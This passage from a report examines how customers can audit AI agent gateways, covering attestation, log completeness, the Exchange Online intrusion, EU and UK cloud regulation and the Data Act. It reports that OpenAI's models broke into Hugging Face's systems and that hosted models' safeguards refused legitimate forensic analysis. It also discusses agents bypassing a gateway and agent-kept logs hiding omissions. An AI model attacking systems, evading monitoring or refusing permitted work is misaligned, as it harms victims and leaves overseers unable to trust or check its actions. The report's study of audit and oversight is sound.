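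Attestation also makes a fork harder to adopt, because the forked software would produce a different measurement from the version customers had approved. If the retailer's bank accepted refund requests only from servers with an approved measurement, it would refuse requests from servers running the fork until someone had tested the new software and approved its measurement. Before signing a contract, a customer that wants a realistic chance of leaving could therefore test its agents with the DPU's functions switched off to find out which of its rules still work.

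## Audits and incident reports: who can check that the rules were enforced

Anyone can read the published code of OpenShell or Cedar, but the code doesn't show what one company's engine did on a particular day. To check whether the agent followed the refund rules in March, the retailer's auditor has to establish which rules were in force, that the engine was running the published code, that every request passed through it, and that its log is complete and unaltered. With a hosted gateway, much of that evidence comes from the vendor whose work the auditor is checking.

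### Making a claim that an auditor can check

Companies often make claims such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records needed to check it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, a retailer could specify the policy, actions and dates by claiming that "every refund the agent paid from 1 to 31 March complied with version 3 of the refund policy". Once the claim also specifies the records and the rule, the verdict can be that the records support it, contradict it, or are not enough to settle it.

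An auditor can contradict the claim with one $620 refund that clearly broke the rules, even if half the other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence about every refund. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories with the same log. In one, the agent paid only the refunds in the log. In the other, it also paid a $900 refund that nobody recorded. An auditor who has only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second.

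| What the auditor must establish | What the vendor needs to supply | What the auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules were in force | Each version of the rules, with the time the engine began to apply it | The retailer's own copies |
| The engine was the published one | An attestation, plus the code and build instructions | A copy that the auditor builds from the same code |
| Every action passed through it | The network settings and an identifier for each call | The tools' own records |
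| The log is complete and unaltered | Signed entries and regular checkpoints | Earlier copies and the tools' records |

The rules are usually the easiest part, because the retailer writes them and can keep every version. But the engine may not start applying a new rule as soon as someone saves it. For example, an OpenShell supervisor that loses contact with its management server keeps using the old rules. Each log entry should therefore include the version of the rules that the engine used for that decision.

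### Attestation: measurement, signing and verification

The auditor can use attestation to check which software was running. The hardware first measures the policy engine as it loads by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The engine would typically run in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's operator can't read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel's version also stops the operator's software from altering the memory.

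The processor then signs the measurement with a private key. The signed report includes a nonce, a random number the auditor has just sent, so nobody can reuse a report from before the software changed.

Finally, the auditor verifies the report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks: the signature must trace through a chain of certificates to the processor's manufacturer, the measurement must match one the auditor trusts, and the nonce must be fresh.

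What the auditor learns from the second check depends on where the correct measurement comes from. If the engine's code is public and everyone who compiles it gets an identical file, the auditor can work out the measurement without the vendor's help. If the code is closed, the vendor has to supply it. A match then shows that the vendor is running the program it promised to run, but the auditor still doesn't know how that program behaves. AWS's customers would have this problem even though Cedar is open, because AWS hasn't published the code of the gateway around it.

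A valid report also describes the software only as it was at launch. An attacker who exploits a fault in the genuine engine an hour later may leave the measurement unchanged. And the report can't show that the retailer's requests went to that engine rather than to another copy. The designers can address this second problem by having the engine create a key at start-up, include the key in the attestation and sign each decision with it.

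### Where trust returns to the vendor

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines attestation on Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor for AI. This attestation covers the processor's firmware and driver, so a policy engine would need a separate one from the server's main processor. But the paper shows in detail how much a customer relies on the chip's maker.

Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. When the chip starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign its reports. The verifier, the program that checks a report, collects a chain of five certificates ending in Nvidia's root certificate and checks with an Nvidia service whether any of them is no longer valid. It then gets the report, which can hold up to 64 measurements, and compares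 the measurements with a list of correct values from another Nvidia service.

Customers can run this verifier on their own virtual machines. It uses its own stored copy of Nvidia's root certificate, so a tampered driver can't substitute a false one. But Nvidia still makes the chip, certifies its key, decides which certificates to cancel and publishes the values that count as correct. Some chip makers and cloud companies also offer to run the verifier, and customers who accept rely on a vendor for the result too. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a way to identify graphics processors without a vendor's key, and lists trust in the vendor's keys as a condition of Nvidia's scheme.

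Outsiders can examine such a system, but it takes a lot of work. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to piece together the design of Nvidia's system from patents, published driver code and intercepted messages, because most of it is closed. They found that Nvidia's talks and patents attribute attestation to two different parts of the chip. They also found 1,042 control fields that still returned data in the protected mode, and asked Nvidia to explain why they were needed. Researchers have broken some attestation schemes, so a valid attestation report is strong evidence but not proof.

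Attestation is most useful to an auditor when different companies make the chip and run the service. If the retailer rents a server with an Intel processor from a cloud company, the cloud company's staff can't easily forge Intel's signature. The retailer still has to trust Intel, but Intel has little reason to hide the cloud company's mistakes. Google lacks this separation when it signs attestations about its own service with its own hardware. The separation is also weaker for Sentry's signed telemetry, which comes from Nvidia's software running on Nvidia's DPU.

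### Sixty missing calls

Even a perfect attestation can't show that every action reached the engine. Suppose the retailer's tools record 10,000 calls from its agents in one month, but the gateway's log shows only 9,940 allowed calls. The other 60 either bypassed the gateway or passed through it without leaving a record. An auditor who looked only at the gateway's log would find 9,940 entries with valid signatures and no sign of a problem.

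Comparing the total number of calls in the gateway's log and the tools' records can understate how many are missing from the log. Suppose the gateway logged 9,940 calls and the tools recorded 10,000. The totals differ by 60, but if 20 of the gateway's entries have no matching call in the tools' records, 80 calls are missing from the log. Those 20 entries might be calls that failed on the way to the tool, or they might be false. To find both the missing and the unmatched entries, the auditor needs an identifier that appears in both sets of records and has to check each set against the other.

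An auditor who samples entries from the gateway's log and traces them to the tools would never find the 60 missing calls, however large the sample. A random sample of 100 calls from the tools' records would have about a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 500 about a 95 percent chance. If the auditor can get both sets of records, there is little reason to sample, because a computer can compare all 10,000 calls.

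The auditor then has to find out what happened. In one of Zhao's illustrative cases, a company's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao withholds a verdict until another record shows who sent the email. If the retailer's 60 calls all arrived within ten minutes, a logging failure would be the most likely explanation. If they came from a network address other than the gateway's, the agent probably had a way around the gateway.

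Only someone with records from outside the vendor's system can make this comparison. The retailer can if it runs its own payment system, and its bank may also have a list of refunds. But the auditor has nothing to compare if the refund tool keeps no records. If the tool also runs on the vendor's cloud and writes to the same monitoring service as the gateway, a single fault could remove both the tool's records and the gateway's.

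Whether a record is independent depends on whose work the auditor is checking. Zhao treats the mail gateway as independent because the audit concerns the team that runs the agent, and that team can't alter the gateway's log. For the same reason, AWS's log is good evidence about the retailer's conduct. But if the auditor is checking whether AWS's gateway worked, the retailer's payment records are the independent ones.

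Signatures don't remove the need for a second record. Zhao describes an experiment by Dai and colleagues on a log that the software running an agent kept about itself. Each entry included a hash of the one before, forming a hash chain. The chain exposed none of the 28 omissions and false entries that the researchers introduced, while a log kept outside the agent's software exposed all of them. A hash chain can reveal that an entry was changed after it was written, but not that it was false from the start or never written. Someone who controls the whole log can also rewrite the entire chain undetected, unless an outsider holds a checkpoint, such as a copy of the latest hash from each day.

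A log can also record every action but omit details the auditor needs. If an entry shows only that the engine allowed a refund, the auditor can't tell whether the amount was below $500. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard on agents' identities, published in September 2026, requires logs to include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. If the retailer requires a manager to approve large refunds, a click in the agent's chat window is weak evidence of approval, because the agent's own software records it. A record in the retailer's login system showing who approved which amount for which customer would be much stronger evidence.

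### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the best public account of customers depending on a vendor's logs, although the incident did not involve AI agents. The board was a panel of US government and industry experts. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email at 22 organisations that used Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge login tokens.

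The US State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 and 16 June. It had paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of each time someone opened mailbox items, and its security staff had written their own alert for unusual entries. The board heard that few organisations studied this log closely, so the department also needed staff who knew how to use it.

The Commerce Department did not have the licence. Microsoft switched on the extra logging when it told the department about the intrusion a week later, but it couldn't supply the earlier records because it had never collected them. It shared parts of other logs instead. Microsoft first reported that the hackers had taken the department's data on 21 June, but logs it provided later showed that they had first got in on 6 June. Victims in Britain also lacked the extra logs, which made it harder for the National Cyber Security Centre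 to verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity.

Microsoft also lacked some of the evidence it needed about its own systems. In September 2023 it said publicly that the hackers had probably obtained the key from a file created when a system crashed. It realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence the key had ever been in such a file, but it did not correct the explanation until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Customers had relied on the explanation when judging the risk of staying with Microsoft and, unlike CrowdStrike's customers in 2024, could not check it.

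The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for security logs and keep them for at least six months by default. It said the logs should cover all access to customers' business data, including access by the cloud company itself. It also wanted cloud companies to record every use of their most important keys and keep those records for at least two years after a key expires. The equivalent for an agent gateway would be to give customers a record of every time the vendor's staff changed the engine or opened its logs.

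Microsoft had already promised in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* (July 2023) that customers on the standard plan would get the detailed email logs and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. It also doubled the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had been working with the company on this for more than a year. But Microsoft noted in later guidance that customers still had to switch on two kinds of search record, which it called critical for tracking attackers.

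Wider access doesn't help if the vendor loses the records. In September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's monitoring software caused the company to lose some of the security logs it collected for customers over more than two weeks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The affected products included Entra, which Microsoft now also uses to manage agents' identities. Microsoft notified the affected customers. An auditor following Zhao's method would have to leave any claim that depended on the missing entries unresolved, and would report the loss as a separate failing.

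A log can also be incomplete because some events were never recorded. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* records a researcher's report that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, could summarise a file without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025 but reportedly chose not to notify customers. Customers who had only Microsoft's log would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

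All three cases involve Microsoft. Its products are extremely common and the US government investigated it unusually closely, so the cases don't show that its logs are worse than those of AWS or Google. Incident reports show what can go wrong with a vendor's logs but not how often it does, because they cover only failures that someone noticed and made public.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Investigators need to be able to analyse the records as well as obtain them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions on its own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the log with leading AI models from commercial services. The services' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because the safeguards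 couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and ran it on its own machines. The model helped staff reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already started this reconstruction when the two companies' security teams made contact.

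This first-hand account supports what Nvidia said about the blocked analysis, but Hugging Face drew a more cautious lesson. It said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. A retailer that plans to analyse its decision logs with its cloud vendor's AI service should test beforehand whether the service will accept records of an attack.

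Hugging Face's own records covered only its side of the attack, and when it published its account, it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI had that information, and outside investigators could study it only on terms that OpenAI accepted. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine, and its own investigation and planned repairs were outside the scope. When the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

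METR took no payment for the work but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI went well beyond its first offer by providing the extra transcripts, but it could have refused. A customer whose vendor refuses after an incident has no remedy unless its contract already includes a right to the records.

Investigators can also lose their independence. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. In July, Hugging Face was investigating an attack by another company's models. If attackers reached Hugging Face through a flaw in OpenShell or Sentry, it would be reporting on a product of its owner, Nvidia.

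### One shared component and one maintainer

An auditor could confirm all four facts and still miss a flaw in the published software. The 2025 flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, for example, could have let one customer's program escape its container and reach another customer's data on a shared machine. A company running the affected version would have passed an attestation check, because it was running exactly the software Nvidia had released.

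Every company that used the affected versions was exposed at the same time. If twenty companies had each written their own toolkit, an attacker would probably have needed a different flaw for each. A hosted service can create the same danger. In the Exchange Online intrusion, an attacker with one stolen key could open almost any customer's mailbox because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens.

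But some of those twenty companies would have had nobody who could find or fix their flaws. Nvidia can pay specialists to maintain the toolkit and test each fix on many kinds of machine. A vendor that hosts the software can also protect all its customers at once. Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on 24 June 2023, nine days after the State Department first noticed unusual activity, and the hackers almost immediately went back to sending deceptive emails.

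A well-funded maintainer can still be careless. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft stopped replacing its older type of signing key in 2021, after a replacement contributed to a major outage, and that it lacked protections other large cloud companies had. The benefit of a single maintainer therefore depends partly on whether outsiders can see how well it does the work.

After Nvidia publishes a repair, an auditor can use a new attestation measurement to confirm that a cloud company has installed the repair.

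### Which laws require logs and audits

The law requires few of these records. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The retailer's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked its job applicants would. Zhao points out that Article 12, which sets this requirement, doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

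Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require a system's provider and its deployer to keep the logs for at least six months. The provider is the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer is the company that uses it. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the retailer stores its gateway's decision log in its own AWS account and chooses how long to keep it, that log is probably under its control. The retailer doesn't control AWS's internal records of changes to the engine, so it has no duty to keep them. These two articles don't require AWS to keep them either, because supplying a gateway doesn't make AWS the provider or deployer of the retailer's hiring agent.

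Article 25 comes closer to covering an infrastructure vendor. A company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement could cover a hosted gateway or Sentry. The article exempts tools and components released under a free and open-source licence, so it would not apply to OpenShell. Customers who run OpenShell already have its code and logs, however. The Act leaves the details to the two companies, so a large bank may be able to demand the right to inspect the engine, while a retailer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

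None of this applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first US state to require large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo independent audits every year, beginning in 2028. Google might therefore face an audit because it develops Gemini, but not because it sells Agent Gateway. The law would not cover a company that sold only gateways or chips.

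Voluntary guidance goes further in one respect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build in logging, and deployers to configure it and protect the logs. Where several agents work together, it gives the operator of the orchestration layer responsibility for keeping records consistent across organisations. Under this guidance, a cloud company that ran the layer would have that responsibility.

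Many customers therefore rely on audits that the vendor arranges. Cloud companies commonly hire accounting firms to examine whether their security controls worked over a period of months and to report the results in a SOC 2 report. The retailer can learn from such a report whether AWS restricts and reviews changes to its software, which the retailer could hardly check for itself. But the report won't show whether the gateway missed 60 of the retailer's calls in March. To find that out, the retailer needs its own tool records, the gateway's full log and a contract that lets its auditor ask AWS about any differences between the two.

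## Market investigations and interoperability laws: what they found and changed

A retailer can ask AWS for audit rights in its contract, but it can't make AWS reveal how many other customers have left or how much profit it earns from those who stay. Competition authorities can demand such figures from every large cloud company, and those in the UK and the EU have done so. The EU has also passed laws that help customers switch suppliers and combine products from different ones. The investigations covered cloud services as a whole, so only some of their findings apply to agent gateways.

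### The UK cloud investigation

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began studying the cloud market in 2022, according to the law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took over in 2023 and investigated for almost two years. It examined the cloud companies' market shares, profits, prices and new business, and gathered evidence from customers. It also compared the prices Microsoft charged rival cloud providers for its software with those it charged its own cloud customers.

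The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020. The CMA reports market shares as ranges for the UK and the European Economic Area combined.

| Share of supply in 2024 | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (processing, storage and networking) | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
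| Platform services (tools to build, run and manage applications) | 20–30% | 10–20% | 5–10% |

A hosted agent gateway would probably count as a platform service. More companies compete in platform services than in infrastructure, but the CMA found that platform companies put little competitive pressure on infrastructure companies because they rely on those companies for computing power.

Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch cloud provider each year. The CMA also found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, and that many customers thought moving would cost more than it was worth. Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence of lock-in. The switching rate alone would be weaker evidence, because customers also praised the quality and innovation of the services and may stay because they are satisfied. The rate counts customers, not spending,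 so it doesn't show how much work large customers move between clouds without leaving either.

The CMA identified two main kinds of barrier. The first is egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out of their networks. These fees most affect small customers and those with a lot of stored data. The second is technical. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, staff trained on one cloud lack skills for another, and connections between clouds can be slow.

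The CMA was unconcerned by some practices that tie customers to a supplier. Many customers commit to a minimum spend in return for a discount, but the CMA found that rivals could match these deals profitably. It also found that the free credits large cloud companies give away were not currently causing harm, but warned that they could if they grew.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft's software licensing weakened its two most important cloud competitors, AWS and Google. Both need Windows Server and other Microsoft programs to serve many of their customers, and Microsoft charged them more for some of these programs than it charged some customers on its own cloud, Azure. A vendor with a widely used identity system could similarly disadvantage rival agent gateways by charging more to use the system with them.

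As an illustration, the CMA calculated that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if cloud prices were 5 percent too high. It did not estimate the actual overcharge.

Both companies rejected the decision, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) still called the market "intensely competitive" and noted that Google had grown faster than Amazon or Microsoft in the last quarter of 2025. Google's growth is good evidence of competition for new work, but weaker evidence of competition for customers who have already built their systems on one cloud.

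### What the CMA did next

The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on their cloud businesses. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to start that process for now. Instead, the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out changes the two companies had agreed to make.

Microsoft and AWS both promised UK customers 180 days of free data transfers when they leave, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. The offer also covers customers who move only one service. Both companies also agreed to charge no more than cost when a customer regularly moves data between two clouds, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

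These concessions would save the retailer almost nothing on its enforcement layer. If its agents make 10,000 tool calls a month and each decision log entry takes up two kilobytes, three years of logs would come to about 0.7 gigabytes. At nine cents a gigabyte, a typical list price for egress, moving them would cost less than seven cents. Most of the retailer's expense would come from rewriting rules, reconnecting identities and testing the new engine.

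Some of the companies' other changes are more useful for that work. In November 2025 AWS announced a way for customers to use their AWS identities with outside services, and it has promised to make security easier to manage across several clouds. Both companies also support MCP for connecting agents to tools. The CMA expects AI coding agents to make switching easier, "at least to a degree".

Kip Meek, who chaired the investigation, called the board's approach "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, replied that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. Steptoe sided with the CMA, arguing that the market has several large suppliers and that strong intervention in one part of such an interconnected industry is risky.

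Hansford's objection applies less to the egress terms, because the companies agreed to write them into UK customers' contracts, so a customer could enforce them in court. Customers have no similar right to the multi-cloud management interface that AWS said it would continue to develop.

In October, the CMA said the companies could take further steps, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). On 19 November it began gathering evidence on how cloud developers use Kubernetes and identity and access management systems, which determine which people and programs may use a service. Agent gateways depend on these access systems, so the CMA is now examining one part of the enforcement layer directly.

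The CMA opened a separate investigation of Microsoft's business software in May 2026, partly because companies were building AI agents into workplace software. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status, and it expects to decide in 2027. It also plans possible further work on interoperability, AI features and security software, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). That work could cover the identity systems through which Microsoft controls agents, but the CMA has not yet imposed any rules on them.

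### The EU designates AWS and Azure

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. A company normally comes under the law if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and the company has a high turnover or stock market value. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that cloud companies had fallen outside the law because they mostly sell to businesses under contracts that make individual users hard to count.

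The law also lets the European Commission designate a company on other evidence. In November 2025 it opened investigations of AWS and Azure, with help from the Dutch competition authority. The Commission considered their size, network effects, switching costs and range of connected products, and heard from customers, competitors and independent software companies.

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. Its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the main reasons: the two are the largest cloud providers in the EU, they have led the market for nearly two decades, and proprietary technical features make it difficult for businesses to leave. The companies have six months to comply and can be fined up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover if they don't.

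Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft criticised the Commission for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). Amazon argued that designation could discourage investment in Europe and raise customers' costs (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). Microsoft's complaint matters for agent gateways because Google also sells one, and the new duties will not apply to it.

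Kirkwood identifies two duties that fit cloud services. Article 6(6) forbids a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between software services they reach through its platform. A customer could cite it if AWS made another company's gateway work badly with agents hosted on AWS. Article 6(9) requires continuous, real-time access to data that users want to take elsewhere. That data could include a continuously updated copy of the decision log.

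However, both articles protect "end users", while the Act treats a company that uses a platform to serve its own customers as a "business user". A retailer running its refund desk on AWS may be a business user. Business users have their own right to data under Article 6(10), but the retailer might have to argue over which software it may freely replace.

The Commission knows that the DMA fits cloud services poorly. A third investigation, still open, will assess whether the DMA's duties need changing. It covers interoperability between clouds, tying and bundling, limited access to data and unbalanced contracts, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act cloud services and AI in focus*. Rules on interoperability or on tying and bundling could directly affect a gateway that uses only its vendor's policy engine.

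### From the cloud to the agent gateway

The two authorities differed on how much AI matters to cloud customers. In July 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected that role to grow. Eleven months later, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) described the companies' AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". The market may have changed between the two findings, or the authorities may have weighed different evidence. "AI tools" includes models and chips as well as gateways.

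The UK switching rate also doesn't measure how often customers replace a gateway. AWS's policy service became generally available only after the UK investigation ended. A customer may be able to put another company's gateway in front of its tools without leaving AWS, and the CMA wouldn't count that as switching clouds. A customer might also spread its data over two clouds but run all its agents through one gateway.

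If fewer than 1 percent of customers leave their cloud in a year, the enforcement layer can't currently be keeping most of the others there, but it could become more important as other barriers fall. In the earlier example, the layer accounted for $150,000 of the retailer's $600,000 exit cost, or 25 percent. If new laws and better tools reduced the other costs from $450,000 to $250,000, the layer's share would rise to 37.5 percent. Regulators who dealt only with data transfers might then find that customers stayed because of the enforcement layer.

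To measure this, an authority could ask each cloud company how many customers use its gateway, how many have replaced it, and whether those who use it leave the cloud less often than similar customers who don't. The last comparison could mislead, because customers who adopt a vendor's gateway are probably already more committed to that vendor.

### Nvidia, Mellanox and the DPU

Nvidia acquired the BlueField DPU, on which its Sentry product runs, when it bought Mellanox in a $6.9 billion deal announced in 2019. Nvidia made the leading AI chips, and Mellanox made equipment that connects servers at high speed. Because data centres often need both, competition authorities asked whether Nvidia could use its strength in one to exclude rivals from the other, the same question economists ask about tying.

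The European Commission cleared the deal without conditions in December 2019. It considered whether the merged company might sell the two products only together or make them work worse with competitors' equipment. It concluded that Nvidia would not be able to shut rivals out or would have too little reason to try.

China's State Administration for Market Regulation was less confident and approved the deal in April 2020 with conditions on sales in China. Nvidia could not force customers to buy its AI chips and Mellanox's equipment together, or give worse prices, service or software functions to those who bought them separately. It had to keep its AI chips compatible with other companies' networking equipment, and Mellanox's equipment compatible with other companies' AI chips. It also had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. Nvidia could apply for release after six years, but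 the conditions bind it until the regulator agrees.

On 15 September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both China's competition law and these conditions. It gave no details and imposed no penalty, but said it would investigate further. Nvidia replied that it complied with the law "in all respects" and would cooperate with agencies examining the effect of export controls on competition. US export rules had stopped Nvidia from selling some of its best chips to China, which may have conflicted with its promise to keep supplying customers there.

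The announcement came during trade talks between China and the US. In November 2025 the White House said China would move to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade agreement. That left the accusation unproven in public, so the case is poor evidence that Nvidia ties its products together. It does show how easily a competition remedy can become part of a wider political dispute.

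The 2020 conditions are more useful as a model. A similar rule for Sentry would forbid Nvidia from withholding DPU functions from customers who preferred another company's agent software, and would require those functions to work with other companies' AI chips. The merger decision gives European customers no such protection. Neither authority could reasonably have foreseen in 2019 that the DPU would later guard AI agents, and the Commission can't reopen a clearance just because a product is being used in a new way. It would have to bring a new case and prove that Nvidia was abusing a dominant position.

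### How a customer switches under the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers a right to leave a cloud provider of any size. Suppose the retailer, now based in the EU, tells AWS on 1 March 2027 that it wants to move its agent gateway elsewhere.

| Step | What the law requires | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The contract can require at most two months' notice | Ends by 1 May |
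| Transition | The provider must help with the move and keep the service running securely, normally for up to 30 days | Ends by 31 May |
| Retrieval | The customer must have at least 30 more days to collect its data | Lasts until at least 30 June |
| Deletion | The provider must then erase the customer's data | After the retrieval period |

If AWS can't complete the move in 30 days for technical reasons, it must explain why within 14 working days of the request, and the transition can then take up to seven months. The retailer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate, and would probably want to, because 30 days is a short time to rewrite rules and run two engines side by side.

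Until 12 January 2027, a provider can charge a customer only what the switch costs the provider. After that date it can't charge for switching, including for moving data out. The ban doesn't cover penalties for ending a fixed contract early, so a retailer that leaves partway through a three-year contract might still face a large bill.

The provider must tell customers in the contract which data they can take with them. This must include at least all "exportable data", which the Act defines as the data a customer puts into the service or generates by using it, including metadata. The definition excludes material protected by the provider's or a third party's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. The provider must also keep an online register of the formats the data is available in. According to the CMA, AWS has published such a register for more than 200 services, so the retailer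 could look up its gateway before signing.

The provider's other duties depend on the kind of service. For basic infrastructure, it must take reasonable steps to help the customer achieve "functional equivalence", meaning that the new service gives materially comparable results for the features the two services share. For platform services and finished software, it must instead offer open interfaces free of charge and follow any interoperability standards the EU has listed for that type of service. If there are none, it must export the data in a commonly used, machine-readable format.

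Services built mainly for a single customer are exempt from some of these duties, and test versions offered for a limited time are exempt from all the switching rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed lighter duties for some older contracts for customised services and for smaller providers. A standard gateway from AWS, Google or Microsoft wouldn't fit either group.

### Rules, identities and logs under the Data Act

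The Act doesn't mention agent gateways, but its definitions are fairly clear about most of what the retailer would want to take. A court might read some of those definitions differently.

| Item in the gateway | Is it exportable data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the retailer wrote | Almost certainly | The retailer put them into the service |
| Rules the service generated from the retailer's English | Probably | The retailer's use of the service produced them |
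| Decision log | Probably | It records the retailer's use, and the definition includes metadata |
| List of agents and their permissions | Probably | The retailer supplied or generated it |
| Agents' private keys and access tokens | Probably not | Copying them could weaken security, and another cloud may not accept them |
| The vendor's engine code and attack-detection models | No | They are the vendor's property |
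| The vendor's internal record of changes to its engine | Probably not | It describes how the vendor runs the service |

The retailer could therefore demand the log entry for a $180 refund, but probably not the record of a change an AWS engineer made to the engine that morning. The AI Act's logging duties don't cover that record either, so if the retailer suspected that the change had caused a wrong decision, it would need a contractual right to the record.

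A customer may also be unable to use an exported rule as it is. AWS could satisfy a duty to export data by handing over the $200 refund rule in Cedar, but the retailer would still have to translate it.

The Data Act doesn't require the new provider's engine to behave like the old one. The gateway is not basic infrastructure, so even the limited duty to help with functional equivalence probably wouldn't apply. If Cedar rejected a null amount but the retailer's new Rego rule allowed it, neither vendor would have broken the Act. Only a common standard for evaluating rules, with tests for awkward cases such as null amounts, could make different engines produce the same result.

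OpenShell customers gain little from the Act because they already hold their rules and logs. If the retailer ran OpenShell on its own servers, Nvidia wouldn't be providing a cloud service for the retailer to leave. If a cloud company hosted OpenShell for the retailer, the Act's duties would fall on that company. Those duties would not require anyone to supply a substitute for Sentry's hardware.

### What portability did to telephone prices

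The Data Act's ban on switching charges is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, but American telephone companies went through a similar change. Until May 1993, the three digits after 800 in a toll-free number identified the telephone company, so a business that changed companies had to give up a number it might have printed on every advertisement. A federal rule then required telephone companies to look up each number in a shared database, which let businesses keep their numbers when they switched.

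Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, examined how AT&T's prices responded to number portability, which let customers keep their toll-free numbers when they switched carriers. Viard compared AT&T's toll-free contracts with its contracts for virtual private networks, another telephone service for businesses. Portability affected only the toll-free contracts, while many other changes in AT&T's costs and competition affected both. AT&T reduced its margins on toll-free contracts after portability began.

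The result was not obvious in advance, because the toll-free market was growing quickly and AT&T already had a strong reason to keep prices low to win new customers. Viard's findings suggest that it had an even stronger incentive to profit from existing customers. However, the study covers one company's contracts, and the comparison would be misleading if something else had changed the price of toll-free service alone.

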